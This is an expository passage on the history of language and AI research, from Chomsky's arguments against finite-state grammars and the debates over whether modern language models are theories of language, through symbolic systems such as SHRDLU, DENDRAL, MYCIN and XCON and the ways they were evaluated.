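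English has pairs of words that depend on each other across any distance, such as "if" and "then", or "either" and "or". One pair can sit inside another:

*If either the trains have stopped or the roads have flooded, then we should stay.*

The words open in the order "if", "either" and close in the reverse order, "or", "then". If a speaker nests m of these constructions, choosing "if" or "either" each time, there are 2 to the power m possible openings, and each needs a different sequence of closing words. If two openings left the machine in the same state, it could continue in the same ways after both and would sometimes print the wrong closing words. It therefore needs a separate state for every opening, which means 1,024 states for ten constructions. English has no rule that limits m, so no fixed number of states is enough.

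Chomsky's proof that no finite-state grammar can cover English holds only if English is described as having no limit on sentence length, and one can object that nobody nests ten clauses. Chomsky accepted that a finite-state grammar could cover English if linguists set a maximum length, but he thought it would be "so complex as to be of little use or interest". The case for describing English without a limit is that the description is simpler.

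A phrase-structure grammar solves the problem by building phrases inside phrases. Chomsky's small example has these rules:

- Sentence → NounPhrase VerbPhrase
- VerbPhrase → Verb NounPhrase
- NounPhrase → the man, the book
- Verb → took

If we start from "Sentence" and replace one symbol at a time, these rules give "the man took the book". They also give "the book took the man", which is grammatical though absurd. If we add the rule "Sentence → if Sentence then Sentence", it puts in "if" and "then" together and later steps fill in the two sentences, so "if" and "then" always match, however much comes between them.

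Chomsky thought even this was adequate only for a small set of simple sentences. He added transformations, rules that turn one whole structure into another, such as the active "the man took the book" into the passive "the book was taken by the man". A grammar could then describe a core of simple sentences and derive the rest from them.

### Statistics and grammaticality

Chomsky also argued that word statistics cannot explain which sentences are grammatical. This claim is separate from the one about finite-state machines, though later writers often conflate them. He was referring to models that choose each word according to how often it follows the previous few words in a sample of English. The more preceding words such a model uses, the more its output looks like English.

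His counterexample was "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". He assumed that no two neighbouring words in it had ever occurred together, and the same is true of the reversed string, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless". A model of this kind would therefore rule out both, yet English speakers read the first with normal sentence intonation and the second as a list of unrelated words. He concluded that statistical approximation was irrelevant to grammar.

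Unlike the finite-state argument, which is a proof, this one is a claim about how statistical models treat word pairs absent from their data. It works against a model that gives every such pair a probability of zero, but Chomsky did not show that every statistical model must do so.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, Chomsky named the distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about the language, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge in real situations, with limited memory, distractions and slips of the tongue. The distinction allows a grammar to describe what speakers know without accounting for these limits. Miller and Chomsky had already made it in their 1963 handbook chapter *Finitary Models*, where they wrote that a formal description of a language "is not simultaneously a model of the users of that language".

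"The letter the clerk lost arrived" is easy to follow. Adding another clause inside it in the same way gives "the letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived", which most people cannot follow. According to Chomsky, the longer sentence is grammatical because the same rule produced both, and listeners fail to understand it because they run out of memory.

The distinction between competence and performance is reasonable, and other sciences make similar ones. Somebody who makes mistakes in long multiplication may still know how to multiply. But the distinction makes a grammar hard to test, because a linguist can always blame performance when people's behaviour doesn't match the rules. In practice linguists relied mainly on speakers' judgements of whether a sentence sounds right, although those judgements are also performance.

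### From a grammar to a parser

A grammar that produces sentences doesn't provide a method for finding the structure of a given sentence. A program needs a parser to do that. A simple parser starts with "Sentence" and tries the grammar's rules in order until the result matches the words. To parse "the man took the book", it replaces "Sentence" with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and matches "the man" to the noun phrase. It then finds the verb, "took". It tries "the man" again for the remaining noun phrase, which doesn't match, so it backs up, tries "the book" and finishes.

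Parsing is therefore a search, and the search grows quickly in ordinary English. "I saw the man on the hill with the telescope" has five structures if "on the hill" and "with the telescope" can each attach to any suitable earlier phrase. "With the telescope" might describe the man, the hill or the act of seeing. With three such phrases the number of structures is 14, and with four it is 42. People rarely notice more than one or two, because they use what they know about hills and telescopes to interpret the sentence.

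Transformations make parsing harder still, because the parser has to work out which ones produced the sentence and undo them. Early programs that tried this had to check many candidate structures for each sentence. In 1970 William Woods published the augmented transition network, a method that avoided most of this work. It extends a finite-state diagram in two ways. First, an arrow can call another diagram, for example one that reads a noun phrase, and when that diagram is finished, the program returns to where it was. Second, the program has registers, named places where it stores pieces of the sentence, and an arrow can test or change what they hold.

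Here is how such a network reads "the book was taken by the man":

| Words read | What the network does | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the book | Calls the noun-phrase network and stores the result as subject | the book | | |
| was | Stores the verb | the book | be (past) | |
| taken | Finds a past participle while the verb is "be", so treats the sentence as passive and moves the subject to object | someone | take (past) | the book |
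| by | Accepts "by" as introducing the doer, because the sentence is passive | someone | take (past) | the book |
| the man | Calls the noun-phrase network again and replaces "someone" | the man | take (past) | the book |

The result is the same structure that the network would build for "the man took the book". The network undoes the passive in one pass from left to right, without running a transformation backwards. Woods soon used the method in a system that answered geologists' questions about Moon rocks.

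Psychologists also used the augmented transition network as a model of how people understand sentences. In "the witness whom the lawyer questioned", the network has to hold "the witness" in memory until it reaches the missing object after "questioned". In 1978 Eric Wanner and Michael Maratsos interrupted people as they read sentences like this and gave them lists of names to remember. People recalled fewer names when they were interrupted at a point where the network would be holding a phrase. This is better evidence than most programs of the time had, because the network predicted where people would have trouble.

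But a network with registers and unrestricted tests can carry out any computation, so the formalism by itself does not rule out any possible language. Linguists had little basis for objecting to this, since Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie had shown in 1973 that transformational grammars of the 1965 type had the same problem.

### Do transformations take time?

In the early 1960s Miller and his colleagues tried to test transformational grammar. If listeners work out a sentence by undoing its transformations, each extra transformation should make the sentence harder to understand. Psychologists called this idea the derivational theory of complexity.

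The first results supported the theory. In 1964 Miller and Kathryn McKean had people read a sentence, convert it in their heads and then find the converted version in a list. Making a sentence negative took about 0.4 seconds, making it passive took about 0.9, and doing both took about 1.5, close to the sum of the separate times. In 1965 Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock had people hear a sentence followed by eight unrelated words, then repeat the sentence and as many of the words as they could. People recalled a little over five words after a simple active sentence, about four and a half after a passive, and about three and a half after a negative passive. Transformations seemed to take up room in memory.

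Then the exceptions came in:

- Dan Slobin reported in 1966 that people needed extra time to check a passive sentence against a picture when either party could be the doer, as in "the cat is being chased by the dog". The extra time nearly vanished for "the flowers are being watered by the girl", where only one reading makes sense.
- "John phoned the girl up" needed one more transformation than "John phoned up the girl", but people found it no harder.
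- "The boy was hit" came from "the boy was hit by someone" by deleting the last two words, yet the version with the extra step was no harder to understand.
- Grammarians of the time derived "the red house" from "the house which is red". If anything, the shorter phrase is easier.

Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett reviewed this work in a 1974 textbook and concluded that people do recover the structures the grammar describes, but that the experiments gave no good evidence that they do so by running its transformations. Chomsky had also changed the grammar in the meantime. His 1965 theory put markers for negation and questions into the underlying structure, so negative sentences and questions were no longer transformed versions of simple statements, which the experimenters had assumed they were.

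The results don't refute transformational grammar. In the early 1980s Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg pointed out that the prediction depends on listeners carrying out one operation at a time. If they can do several at once, a sentence with more transformations need not take longer to understand. A grammar predicts reaction times only in combination with a theory of how people use it, and nobody had a well-supported one. Many psychologists concluded that changes in linguistic theory were a poor guide to experiments, and they turned to studying comprehension strategies and meaning.

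### Quarrels between AI and linguistics

AI researchers shared the belief in explicit rules, but many doubted that linguists were writing the right ones. Roger Schank, who worked at Stanford and then Yale, thought a program should go from words to meaning as directly as possible and use grammar only when it helped. His conceptual dependency theory represented actions with about eleven basic acts, including ATRANS, the transfer of possession, and PTRANS, the physical movement of an object.

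"John gave Mary a book" and "Mary received a book from John" both become a single ATRANS, with John as the source, Mary as the recipient and the book as the object. "John sold Mary a book" becomes two transfers that cause each other, one of the book and one of money. A program can then draw conclusions from the act, such as that the recipient now has the object, whatever verb the speaker used. Schank had some support from psychology. Jacqueline Sachs found in 1967 that within about half a minute listeners could no longer tell whether the wording of a sentence had changed, though they still noticed changes in its meaning.

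The difficulty was choosing the basic acts. Walking, limping and marching all become PTRANS by moving the feet, so the structure has to record their differences elsewhere. Schank's only test of whether he had the right eleven acts was whether the programs worked.

Terry Winograd, at MIT, instead based the grammar of SHRDLU, his program for conversing about toy blocks, on the work of Michael Halliday, a British linguist who described language as a network of choices that a speaker makes for a purpose. For example, a clause is an order, a statement or a question, and a question asks either for yes or no or for a missing item. These distinctions were useful to a program because each required a different action, such as carrying out a plan or looking up a fact. Winograd wrote the grammar as procedures that could call routines for interpreting meaning partway through a sentence, whereas transformational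 linguists described syntax as a separate system.

By the mid-1970s some AI researchers were offering linguists advice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert of MIT described AI as a new style of thinking about cognition that was having an important effect on the study of language. The linguists B. Elan Dresher and Norbert Hornstein disagreed in *On some supposed contributions of artificial intelligence* (1976), a 78-page article in *Cognition*. Writing from the standpoint of transformational grammar, they attacked the work of Minsky, Schank, Winograd, Wanner and Ronald Kaplan. They maintained that the AI work of the time did not address the essential questions about language and gave no basis for claims of psychological reality.

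Generative linguists mainly want to know how any child can learn any human language, and so what all human languages have in common. A program that answers questions in English about a few blocks doesn't help with this, however well it works, because its programmer could have written rules that no human language uses. Schank and his student Robert Wilensky replied in the same journal in 1977, as did Winograd, whose title referred to the "contested suppositions of generative linguistics". He thought Dresher and Hornstein had mistaken the aims of one school for those of the whole science, and had neglected how people actually produce and understand language.

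Dresher and Hornstein were right that a working program is weak evidence about people, as Simon and Newell had already conceded about the Logic Theorist. But a theory of competence alone was not enough to parse a sentence or predict how long someone takes to understand it. The dispute was still a sore point thirty years later, when Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, complained that Boden's history of cognitive science had cast him as "the demon who almost destroyed the field".

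Neither side proposed learning the rules from large amounts of text. By the late 1980s, IBM's researchers were getting good results in speech recognition and translation from word counts, so they drew little on either side's work.

### Colorless green ideas, revisited

Statistical models have since overturned much of what Chomsky inferred from his famous sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously." In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained a simple model on newspaper text to predict each word from the one before it, using 16 hidden classes. The model learned how strongly each word is linked to each class and which words tend to follow each class. "Colorless" may never come before "green" in a newspaper, but it is used much like other adjectives, and adjectives often come before other adjectives, so the model gave sensible probabilities even to pairs it had never seen. It made Chomsky's sentence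 about 200,000 times more probable than the same words in reverse order.

Chomsky was still right that probability and grammaticality are different things. Futrell and Mahowald give an example from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2 to the power −49, and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2 to the power −55. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

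Researchers get round this by comparing the probabilities a model gives to two words in the same context. After "the keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. In the tests that Futrell and Mahowald report, GPT-2 preferred the correct verb every time after plural subjects and 79% of the time after singular ones. People choose the correct verb about 85% of the time.

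Kabir Ahuja and colleagues answered the objection that the model has read many sentences of just this kind. In 2025 they trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb, so the verb could be agreeing with either its subject or the nearest noun. On test sentences like "the key to the cabinets is on the table", the networks made the verb agree with its subject. Generative linguists had long used children's preference for rules based on sentence structure as evidence of innate grammatical knowledge.

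The mathematical proof about finite-state grammars still holds. A language model with a fixed input length and fixed numerical precision is strictly a finite-state machine, but it has an enormous number of states, which it computes from its weights as needed. When Chomsky dismissed finite-state grammars as too complex to be useful, he was thinking of machines whose states someone would have to list.

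### Possible and impossible languages

In March 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull criticized language models on other grounds in the *New York Times*, arguing that they learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease and so cannot explain why human languages are as they are. Chomsky had made the point before with a joke about a physicist whose theory is "Anything goes", which is compatible with every law of nature but also with everything that never happens.

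Linguists' usual examples of impossible languages have rules that count words, such as "put the negative after the third word". No known language has such a rule, although counting to three is easy. The experimental evidence about people is mixed. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults real rules of Italian and invented counting rules. The adults learned both about equally well, but activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, increased with practice only for the real rules.

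Chomsky and his co-authors cited no test of the models they were writing about. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, ran one. They altered an English corpus in various ways and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, five times per version with different random starts. They compared three families of altered English with controls that were English or very close to it:

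- In the shuffled languages, they reordered the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule.
- In the reversed languages, they inserted a marker at a random place and put the words after it, or all the words, in reverse order.
- In the "hop" languages, the ending that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came four words, or four word-pieces, after the verb.

Every altered language was harder to learn than its control. Randomly shuffled languages were the hardest, while those that shuffled words only within a window of three were fairly close to English in difficulty, and reversed languages were closer still. The overall differences among the hop languages were tiny, so Kallini and colleagues measured how unlikely each model rated the absence of a verb ending where one belonged. The model trained on the normal order rated it the least likely, which suggests it had learned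 its rule best. They also traced how information about the subject moved through the networks and found that all the hop models had learned the same solution, though the one trained on the normal order reached it sooner.

This disproves the claim that language models learn every language equally well, at least for GPT-2, but it doesn't show that they share human limits. GPT-2 learned the counting languages, the ones linguists argue about, nearly as well as the control. It even did better when the rule counted words in word-pieces, the units in which it receives text, than when it counted whole words, though human listeners don't use word-pieces. The experiments also covered only one kind of network and only languages made from English.

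### Is a language model a theory of language?

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a chapter that first circulated in 2023, went much further. He argued that a trained model is itself a scientific theory of language, and illustrated this with gravity. Suppose a physicist isn't sure whether the force falls off with distance or with distance squared. The physicist can write one equation that mixes the two:

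F = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

If an α near 0 fits the measurements best, they support the inverse-square law. Fitting a parameter is therefore a way to choose between theories, and training a network chooses from a vastly larger set. No one had to build in any of the innate principles that generative linguists thought necessary. Piantadosi added that a version of GPT-2 had scored nearly 90% on a standard set of tests of English grammar, and that advocates of Chomsky's recent theories had apparently not entered a competing system.

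The analogy is incomplete because the physicist wrote both laws into the equation and so can tell from α which one fits better, whereas nobody can yet read a theory of English from billions of weights. Piantadosi accepts that this will take further scientific work, and compares the present situation to the period when doctors knew that lemons cured scurvy but not why.

In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) objected to Piantadosi that people acquire language from several orders of magnitude less data than large language models, and called this the central mystery of language learning. Piantadosi had himself put the gap at a factor of at least a few thousand. But he had argued that the models pick up most of the grammar from the first 10 to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears over several years to a decade, and use the rest mainly to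 learn other things, such as facts about the world. In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir defended the older distinctions between competence and performance and between grammatical and likely sentences, arguing that the models make neither.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a language model is supposed to model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), by the philosopher Raphaël Millière, considers performance, competence and acquisition separately. Tests of abilities such as subject-verb agreement suggest that models have a good deal of what linguists call competence. The evidence on acquisition is much weaker, because models and children have such different experience.

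Futrell and Mahowald tried to take a middle position in an article published with 25 commentaries in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2026. They think linguistic theory remains the best description of what speakers know, but that generative linguists were wrong about learning. Those linguists had reasoned that a learner would settle on a bad grammar unless it was restricted to a small set of possible ones. Very large neural networks are so unrestricted that they can memorise their training data, yet they often generalise better than smaller ones. They seem to have a soft bias towards simple patterns, which can largely replace the hard limits that linguists thought necessary.

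Few of the critics accepted this as a compromise. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argued that formal theory explains both the character of human languages and the course of children's learning better than the models do. Resnik, in *Are language models models?*, thought the models were good tools but that calling them cognitive models went too far. He imagined aliens who learned to write by reading everything people had ever written, and asked why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, replied that scientists would be negligent not to study such aliens.

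Futrell and Mahowald also note that Pinker and Prince found a real flaw in the past-tense network, its unordered sound pieces, but that later networks dropped them. They think several objections to today's models will become outdated in the same way, such as that the models learn mostly from English text and don't interact with anyone. This is plausible for objections to the training data, but less so for Resnik's objection, which would apply even to a model that used language perfectly.

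*Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), McCoy's contribution to the debate, argues that language models can also support Chomsky's tradition. The models and generative theories may be more compatible than they appear, since a network could have learned from text the structures that linguists proposed. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible and worth testing, and say it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics. But they think the models' success so far favours the connectionists of the 1980s, who had predicted that something like this would work.

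Some generative linguists accept part of the blame. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, called Piantadosi's dismissal ruthless but deserved, and urged his colleagues to be more rigorous. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, replied that the crisis came from generativists' limited social ambitions and had little to do with rigour.

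Engineers mostly build language models without using any of these theories. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) describes the role of linguistic theory in current model development as "little or absent". Researchers use linguists' concepts later, to test what a finished model has learned about agreement, nested clauses and questions.

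## Demonstrations and field trials of symbolic programs

A working program is good evidence of what its methods can do, even if it shows little about how people think. The strength of that evidence depends largely on who chose the problems. In a scripted demonstration, the program's builder chooses them, so success shows only that the program can handle those inputs. In a controlled trial, outsiders choose the problems and score the answers, ideally without knowing which came from the machine. In a commercial deployment, customers supply the cases, and mistakes cost the company money. Symbolic AI produced well-known examples of all three between 1970 and 1990.

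### SHRDLU's tabletop

Winograd wrote SHRDLU between 1968 and 1970. It held typed conversations in English about a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and moved the objects on request with a simulated arm shown on a screen. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), Winograd said that Minsky wanted to prove his students could do better linguistics than Chomsky's. Minsky suggested a program about children's stories, which he thought were simple, but Winograd wasn't so sure. Others in the laboratory were building robots that moved real blocks, so the two of them settled on a conversation about blocks.

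SHRDLU combined a parser, a planner and a complete model of the table, which the parser could consult as it read. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean putting the pyramid that is now on the block into the box, or putting the pyramid onto the block that is already in the box. When the parser had read "the blue pyramid on the block" as one phrase, SHRDLU searched its model for a blue pyramid standing on a block. If it found none, the parser backed up and tried the shorter phrase "the blue pyramid".

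In SHRDLU, Winograd wrote the meaning of each verb as a procedure. To put a cube on a block, the planner had to find space on the block and grasp the cube. If something stood on the cube, clearing it became a subgoal, which meant finding somewhere to put the obstacle, and so on until the hand could carry out each remaining step directly. SHRDLU kept a record of these goals and used it to answer questions about its own actions. In the published dialogue, the user asks why it moved a certain block, then asks the reason for each answer. SHRDLU replies that it did so to clear a cube, to move that cube, to build the stack, and finally "because you asked me to".

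According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted SHRDLU's dialogue and that the program was never robust enough to work reliably, even on blocks. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he recalled working through the dialogue line by line. SHRDLU would probably answer a new question if it was close to one in the dialogue, but nobody tried to make the program good enough for a stranger to use.

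SHRDLU showed that one program could combine grammar, meaning and planning closely enough to resolve pronouns and explain itself. Nobody counted the questions it failed on, so its error rate is unknown. There was also little reason to expect the method to work elsewhere, since the planner's search was feasible only because the table held so few objects. Researchers at the time had no common test for comparing SHRDLU with a rival. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the evaluation of that period as "organic", meaning that peers weighed many qualities of a piece of work over years. An impressive demonstration could do very well under that system. Winograd left AI to study how people use computers.

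### Frames, scripts and the turn to knowledge

By the 1970s many researchers had concluded that programs needed more knowledge to work outside a toy world, and that cleverer reasoning methods would help much less. Elaine Rich, in a 1983 textbook quoted in Communications of the ACM, listed "intelligence requires knowledge" among the few firm results of AI's first twenty years.

Even very short stories depend on knowledge that the writer leaves out. *Maria went to a restaurant. She ordered the soup. She left a large tip.* Most readers would infer that Maria ate the soup, though this isn't in the text. A program could infer it by looking up a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Proving it from general facts about hunger, money and waiters would take a long search.

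In 1974 Minsky proposed storing such knowledge in frames. A frame describes a typical object or event, with slots for its parts and default values that hold until something contradicts them. A restaurant frame might have a slot for payment with the default "after the meal". A frame for fast-food restaurants would inherit everything except that default, which would be "before the meal". A frame can also contain procedures that run when a slot needs a value. Object-oriented programming, which was being developed at about the same time, works in much the same way.

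Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson applied the idea to sequences of events, which they called scripts, in a 1977 book. Their restaurant script has roles (customer, waiter, cook), props (menu, food, bill) and starting conditions (the customer is hungry and has money). In simplified form, the scenes are:

1. The customer enters, finds a table and sits down.
2. The customer reads the menu and orders, and the waiter takes the order to the cook.
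3. The waiter brings the food and the customer eats it.
4. The customer pays, leaves a tip and goes.

A program built this way, such as Yale's SAM, would match Maria's three sentences to scenes 1, 2 and 4. It would assume that scene 3 also happened, so it could answer that she ate the soup and that a waiter brought it. People seem to do something similar. In 1979 Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner found that people who had read such stories often recalled typical actions that were not in them.

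Scripts go wrong when the situation is unusual. If Maria is a health inspector, or the kitchen catches fire, the program needs other knowledge and a way to recognize when to use it. In the late 1970s Gerald DeJong, also at Yale, built a program called FRUMP that applied simplified scripts to real news stories. According to a well-known anecdote, it read that the Pope's death had shaken the world and reported an earthquake.

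### DENDRAL

Feigenbaum avoided the problem of common sense by choosing narrow subjects in which experts have specialized knowledge. For his first system, DENDRAL, he worked with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg on determining the structure of molecules. A chemist supplied a compound's formula and its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments that form when the molecule breaks up. The formula alone leaves far too many possibilities, since even the simple hydrocarbon C₂₀H₄₂ has 366,319 possible structures.

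DENDRAL used chemists' rules to eliminate most of the possible structures. One rule detected ketones, which contain a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom, with a carbon chain on each side. The carbon-oxygen group has a mass of 12 + 16 = 28. The molecule tends to break on one side of the group or the other, and either break can produce a recorded fragment that includes the group. The masses of these two fragments add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, because both include the group. Butanone, for example, has a mass of 72 and gives fragments of 43 and 57, which add up to 100. If the spectrum contained such a pair, along with strong peaks 28 below each (here 15 and 29, the bare chains), the program concluded that the molecule was a ketone. It then generated only structures that fit, predicted a spectrum for each one and compared the predictions with the real spectrum.

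Much of DENDRAL's chemical knowledge was written into ordinary program code, which made it hard to change. Feigenbaum's group wanted the next system to keep all its expertise in rules. They tried a semantic network first, but chose rules because of their experience with DENDRAL, according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN advised physicians on which antibiotics to give for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the germ. Edward Shortliffe wrote the first version for his doctorate at Stanford. The program had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976) gives an example in *Details of the Consultation System*, which is roughly this: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae,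 a family that includes many gut bacteria.

A separate program, the rule engine, decided which rules to use. It worked backwards from the goal, a method called backward chaining:

1. To recommend treatment, the engine must know whether any organism needs treating.
2. Rule 90 covers this. An organism needs treating if it is associated with significant disease, so the engine must find out whether this one is.
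3. Five rules help to decide that. Under Rule 38, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant, so the engine must find out where the sample came from.
4. No rule can infer the site, so MYCIN asks the physician.
5. With the answer, the engine can evaluate Rule 38, then Rule 90, and so on up to the goal.

With this method, the physician had to enter only facts that some rule needed. If the physician typed "WHY", MYCIN displayed the rule it was working on, and typing it again displayed the rule above that one. The engine contained no medical knowledge, so the team could replace the medical rules with others. They used the empty shell, EMYCIN, for lung tests, electronics and tax advice.

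The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Suppose MYCIN is certain that an organism is gram-negative (1.0), fairly sure that it is rod-shaped (0.8) and less sure that it is aerobic (0.6). The engine takes the weakest of these, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.8, giving 0.48. Now suppose that another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5. For two positive factors X and Y, the engine computes

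X + Y × (1 − X) = 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74

The new evidence closes half of the remaining gap to certainty, and the result is the same in either order.

MYCIN at first handled contrary evidence by subtracting the total against a conclusion from the total in its favour. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the 1984 book that Bruce Buchanan and Shortliffe edited about the project, explains the problem with this method. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and then a single contrary rule of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one rule could cancel all the others. From about 1977 the team also divided the result by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which in this example gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or 0.995.

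Certainty factors still had other faults. Suppose an expert believes that any one of three findings supports a diagnosis with a certainty factor of 0.5, and a patient definitely has all three. MYCIN gives the diagnosis 0.5 if the programmer joins the findings with "or" in one rule, but 0.875 if the programmer writes a separate rule for each. Weak evidence also adds up too quickly, so ten rules of 0.3 produce 0.97. Shortliffe's group knew about these problems by the mid-1970s but left them alone because MYCIN's advice was good. Rough numbers were enough because MYCIN had to find a group of likely organisms to treat, not a single best diagnosis. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later recommended a replacement grounded in probability theory.

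### The blinded trial

The Stanford group evaluated MYCIN three times and improved the method each time. In an earlier study, the judges knew which advice came from the program, and they disagreed about the right treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a study in which the judges did not know which advice was MYCIN's. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records and wrote a summary of each. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

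Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, which were in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each judge first wrote their own recommendation, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable germ |
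|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 each (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

This is much stronger evidence than SHRDLU's dialogue, because MYCIN's builders chose neither the cases nor the scores, and human experts did the same task under the same conditions. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the trial supports the claim that it was as good as Stanford's specialists but doesn't establish that it was better. Ten cases is also a small sample. Yu and colleagues acknowledged this and explained that the judges already had 100 prescriptions to rate.

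The details suggest that MYCIN did well because it checked for rare diseases every time. Five of the seven dangerous omissions by human prescribers came in a single case of tuberculous meningitis. In the three cases where most judges did not approve of MYCIN's prescription, it had chosen penicillin alone, while at least half of the judges wanted two drugs. The trial tested only the reasoning that comes after a person has examined the patient and written up the relevant facts. It did not measure whether MYCIN would help a physician or a patient.

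### Why hospitals did not use it

MYCIN never went into routine use, and the team never tested it on a ward, though they had meant to. They stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978, the year before the trial appeared in print. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, gives mostly practical reasons. A physician would have had to find a free terminal, log in and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most physicians were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics.

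The final chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, acknowledges that the project rested on a mistaken assumption, the "better mousetrap" theory that people would adopt a program if it performed well on an important problem. Its builders later realized that physicians can easily phone a specialist and that few want to type answers to 50 or 60 questions. They could have rewritten MYCIN for smaller computers, but they had just seen how much work it took to rewrite part of DENDRAL.

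They designed their next program, ONCOCIN, to fit the daily routine of a cancer clinic. Physicians there already filled in a form for each patient, and ONCOCIN replaced it with an on-screen version that took five to seven minutes. Stanford's clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. MYCIN's rules went out of date within five years, mainly because new antibiotics had arrived.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

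The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts. Orders often included parts that didn't work together or left out essential ones, so technical staff had to check each order by hand. After DEC failed to automate these checks with conventional programs, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built a rule-based system for the task, first called R1 and later XCON. Its initial release had 480 rules.

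XCON ran its rules forwards, starting from the customer's order. Each rule that applied changed the configuration, for example by adding a missing cable, until the configuration was complete. Backward chaining suits a problem like MYCIN's, which had a fixed list of 120 organisms to consider, much better than it suits building a configuration, because no one can list all the possible configurations in advance.

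By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to the lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. DEC later put the savings from XCON and a related system at more than $40 million a year. These were DEC's own estimates, and it had reason to publicise them, but a firm is unlikely to send tens of thousands of real orders through a program that doesn't work. XCON is the best evidence that symbolic AI could be worth a lot of money on the right task.

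A long deployment also reveals costs that a demonstration or trial doesn't, because both end before conditions change. DEC kept introducing new parts, and each one could require new rules or changes to old ones. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $150,000 a year each, they would have cost under $9 million a year, which DEC could easily afford. Most companies couldn't build such a team, which is one reason the market for expert-system software later collapsed.

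### Brittleness and the cost of rules

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that these programs often succeeded because they were narrow. Narrowness also makes a program brittle, meaning that it fails abruptly, often without any sign of doubt, on cases its programmers didn't foresee. Lenat liked to say that a program for diagnosing skin diseases, given a description of a rusty car, would conclude that the car had measles.

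MYCIN avoided asking whether a man was pregnant only because someone had written a rule that men aren't. No one had written a rule about amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, so when McCarthy deliberately told MYCIN that a sample of it came from a male patient, the program accepted this. A human expert would notice the mistake from general knowledge about bodies, but MYCIN lacked that knowledge. Its rules linked findings directly to conclusions and left out the reasons. The missing reasons also made the rules poor teaching material, as the Stanford team found when they built a tutoring program around them.

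Programmers could in principle fix each gap by adding a rule, but getting rules out of experts was slow. A specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the expert what was wrong. Feigenbaum said that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional, but MYCIN's developers called the process of getting rules from experts "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems".

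They tried several ways round it:

- They built tools that let experts enter rules themselves. These might do for very simple subjects, but as a subject grew more complex, experts seemed to have less time to spend.
- They considered having a program read medical journals, but simplifying the articles for it looked like as much work as writing the rules.
- They thought about learning rules from cases but didn't have the resources to try it. When several rules combine to produce a wrong answer, it is also hard to tell which one to blame.

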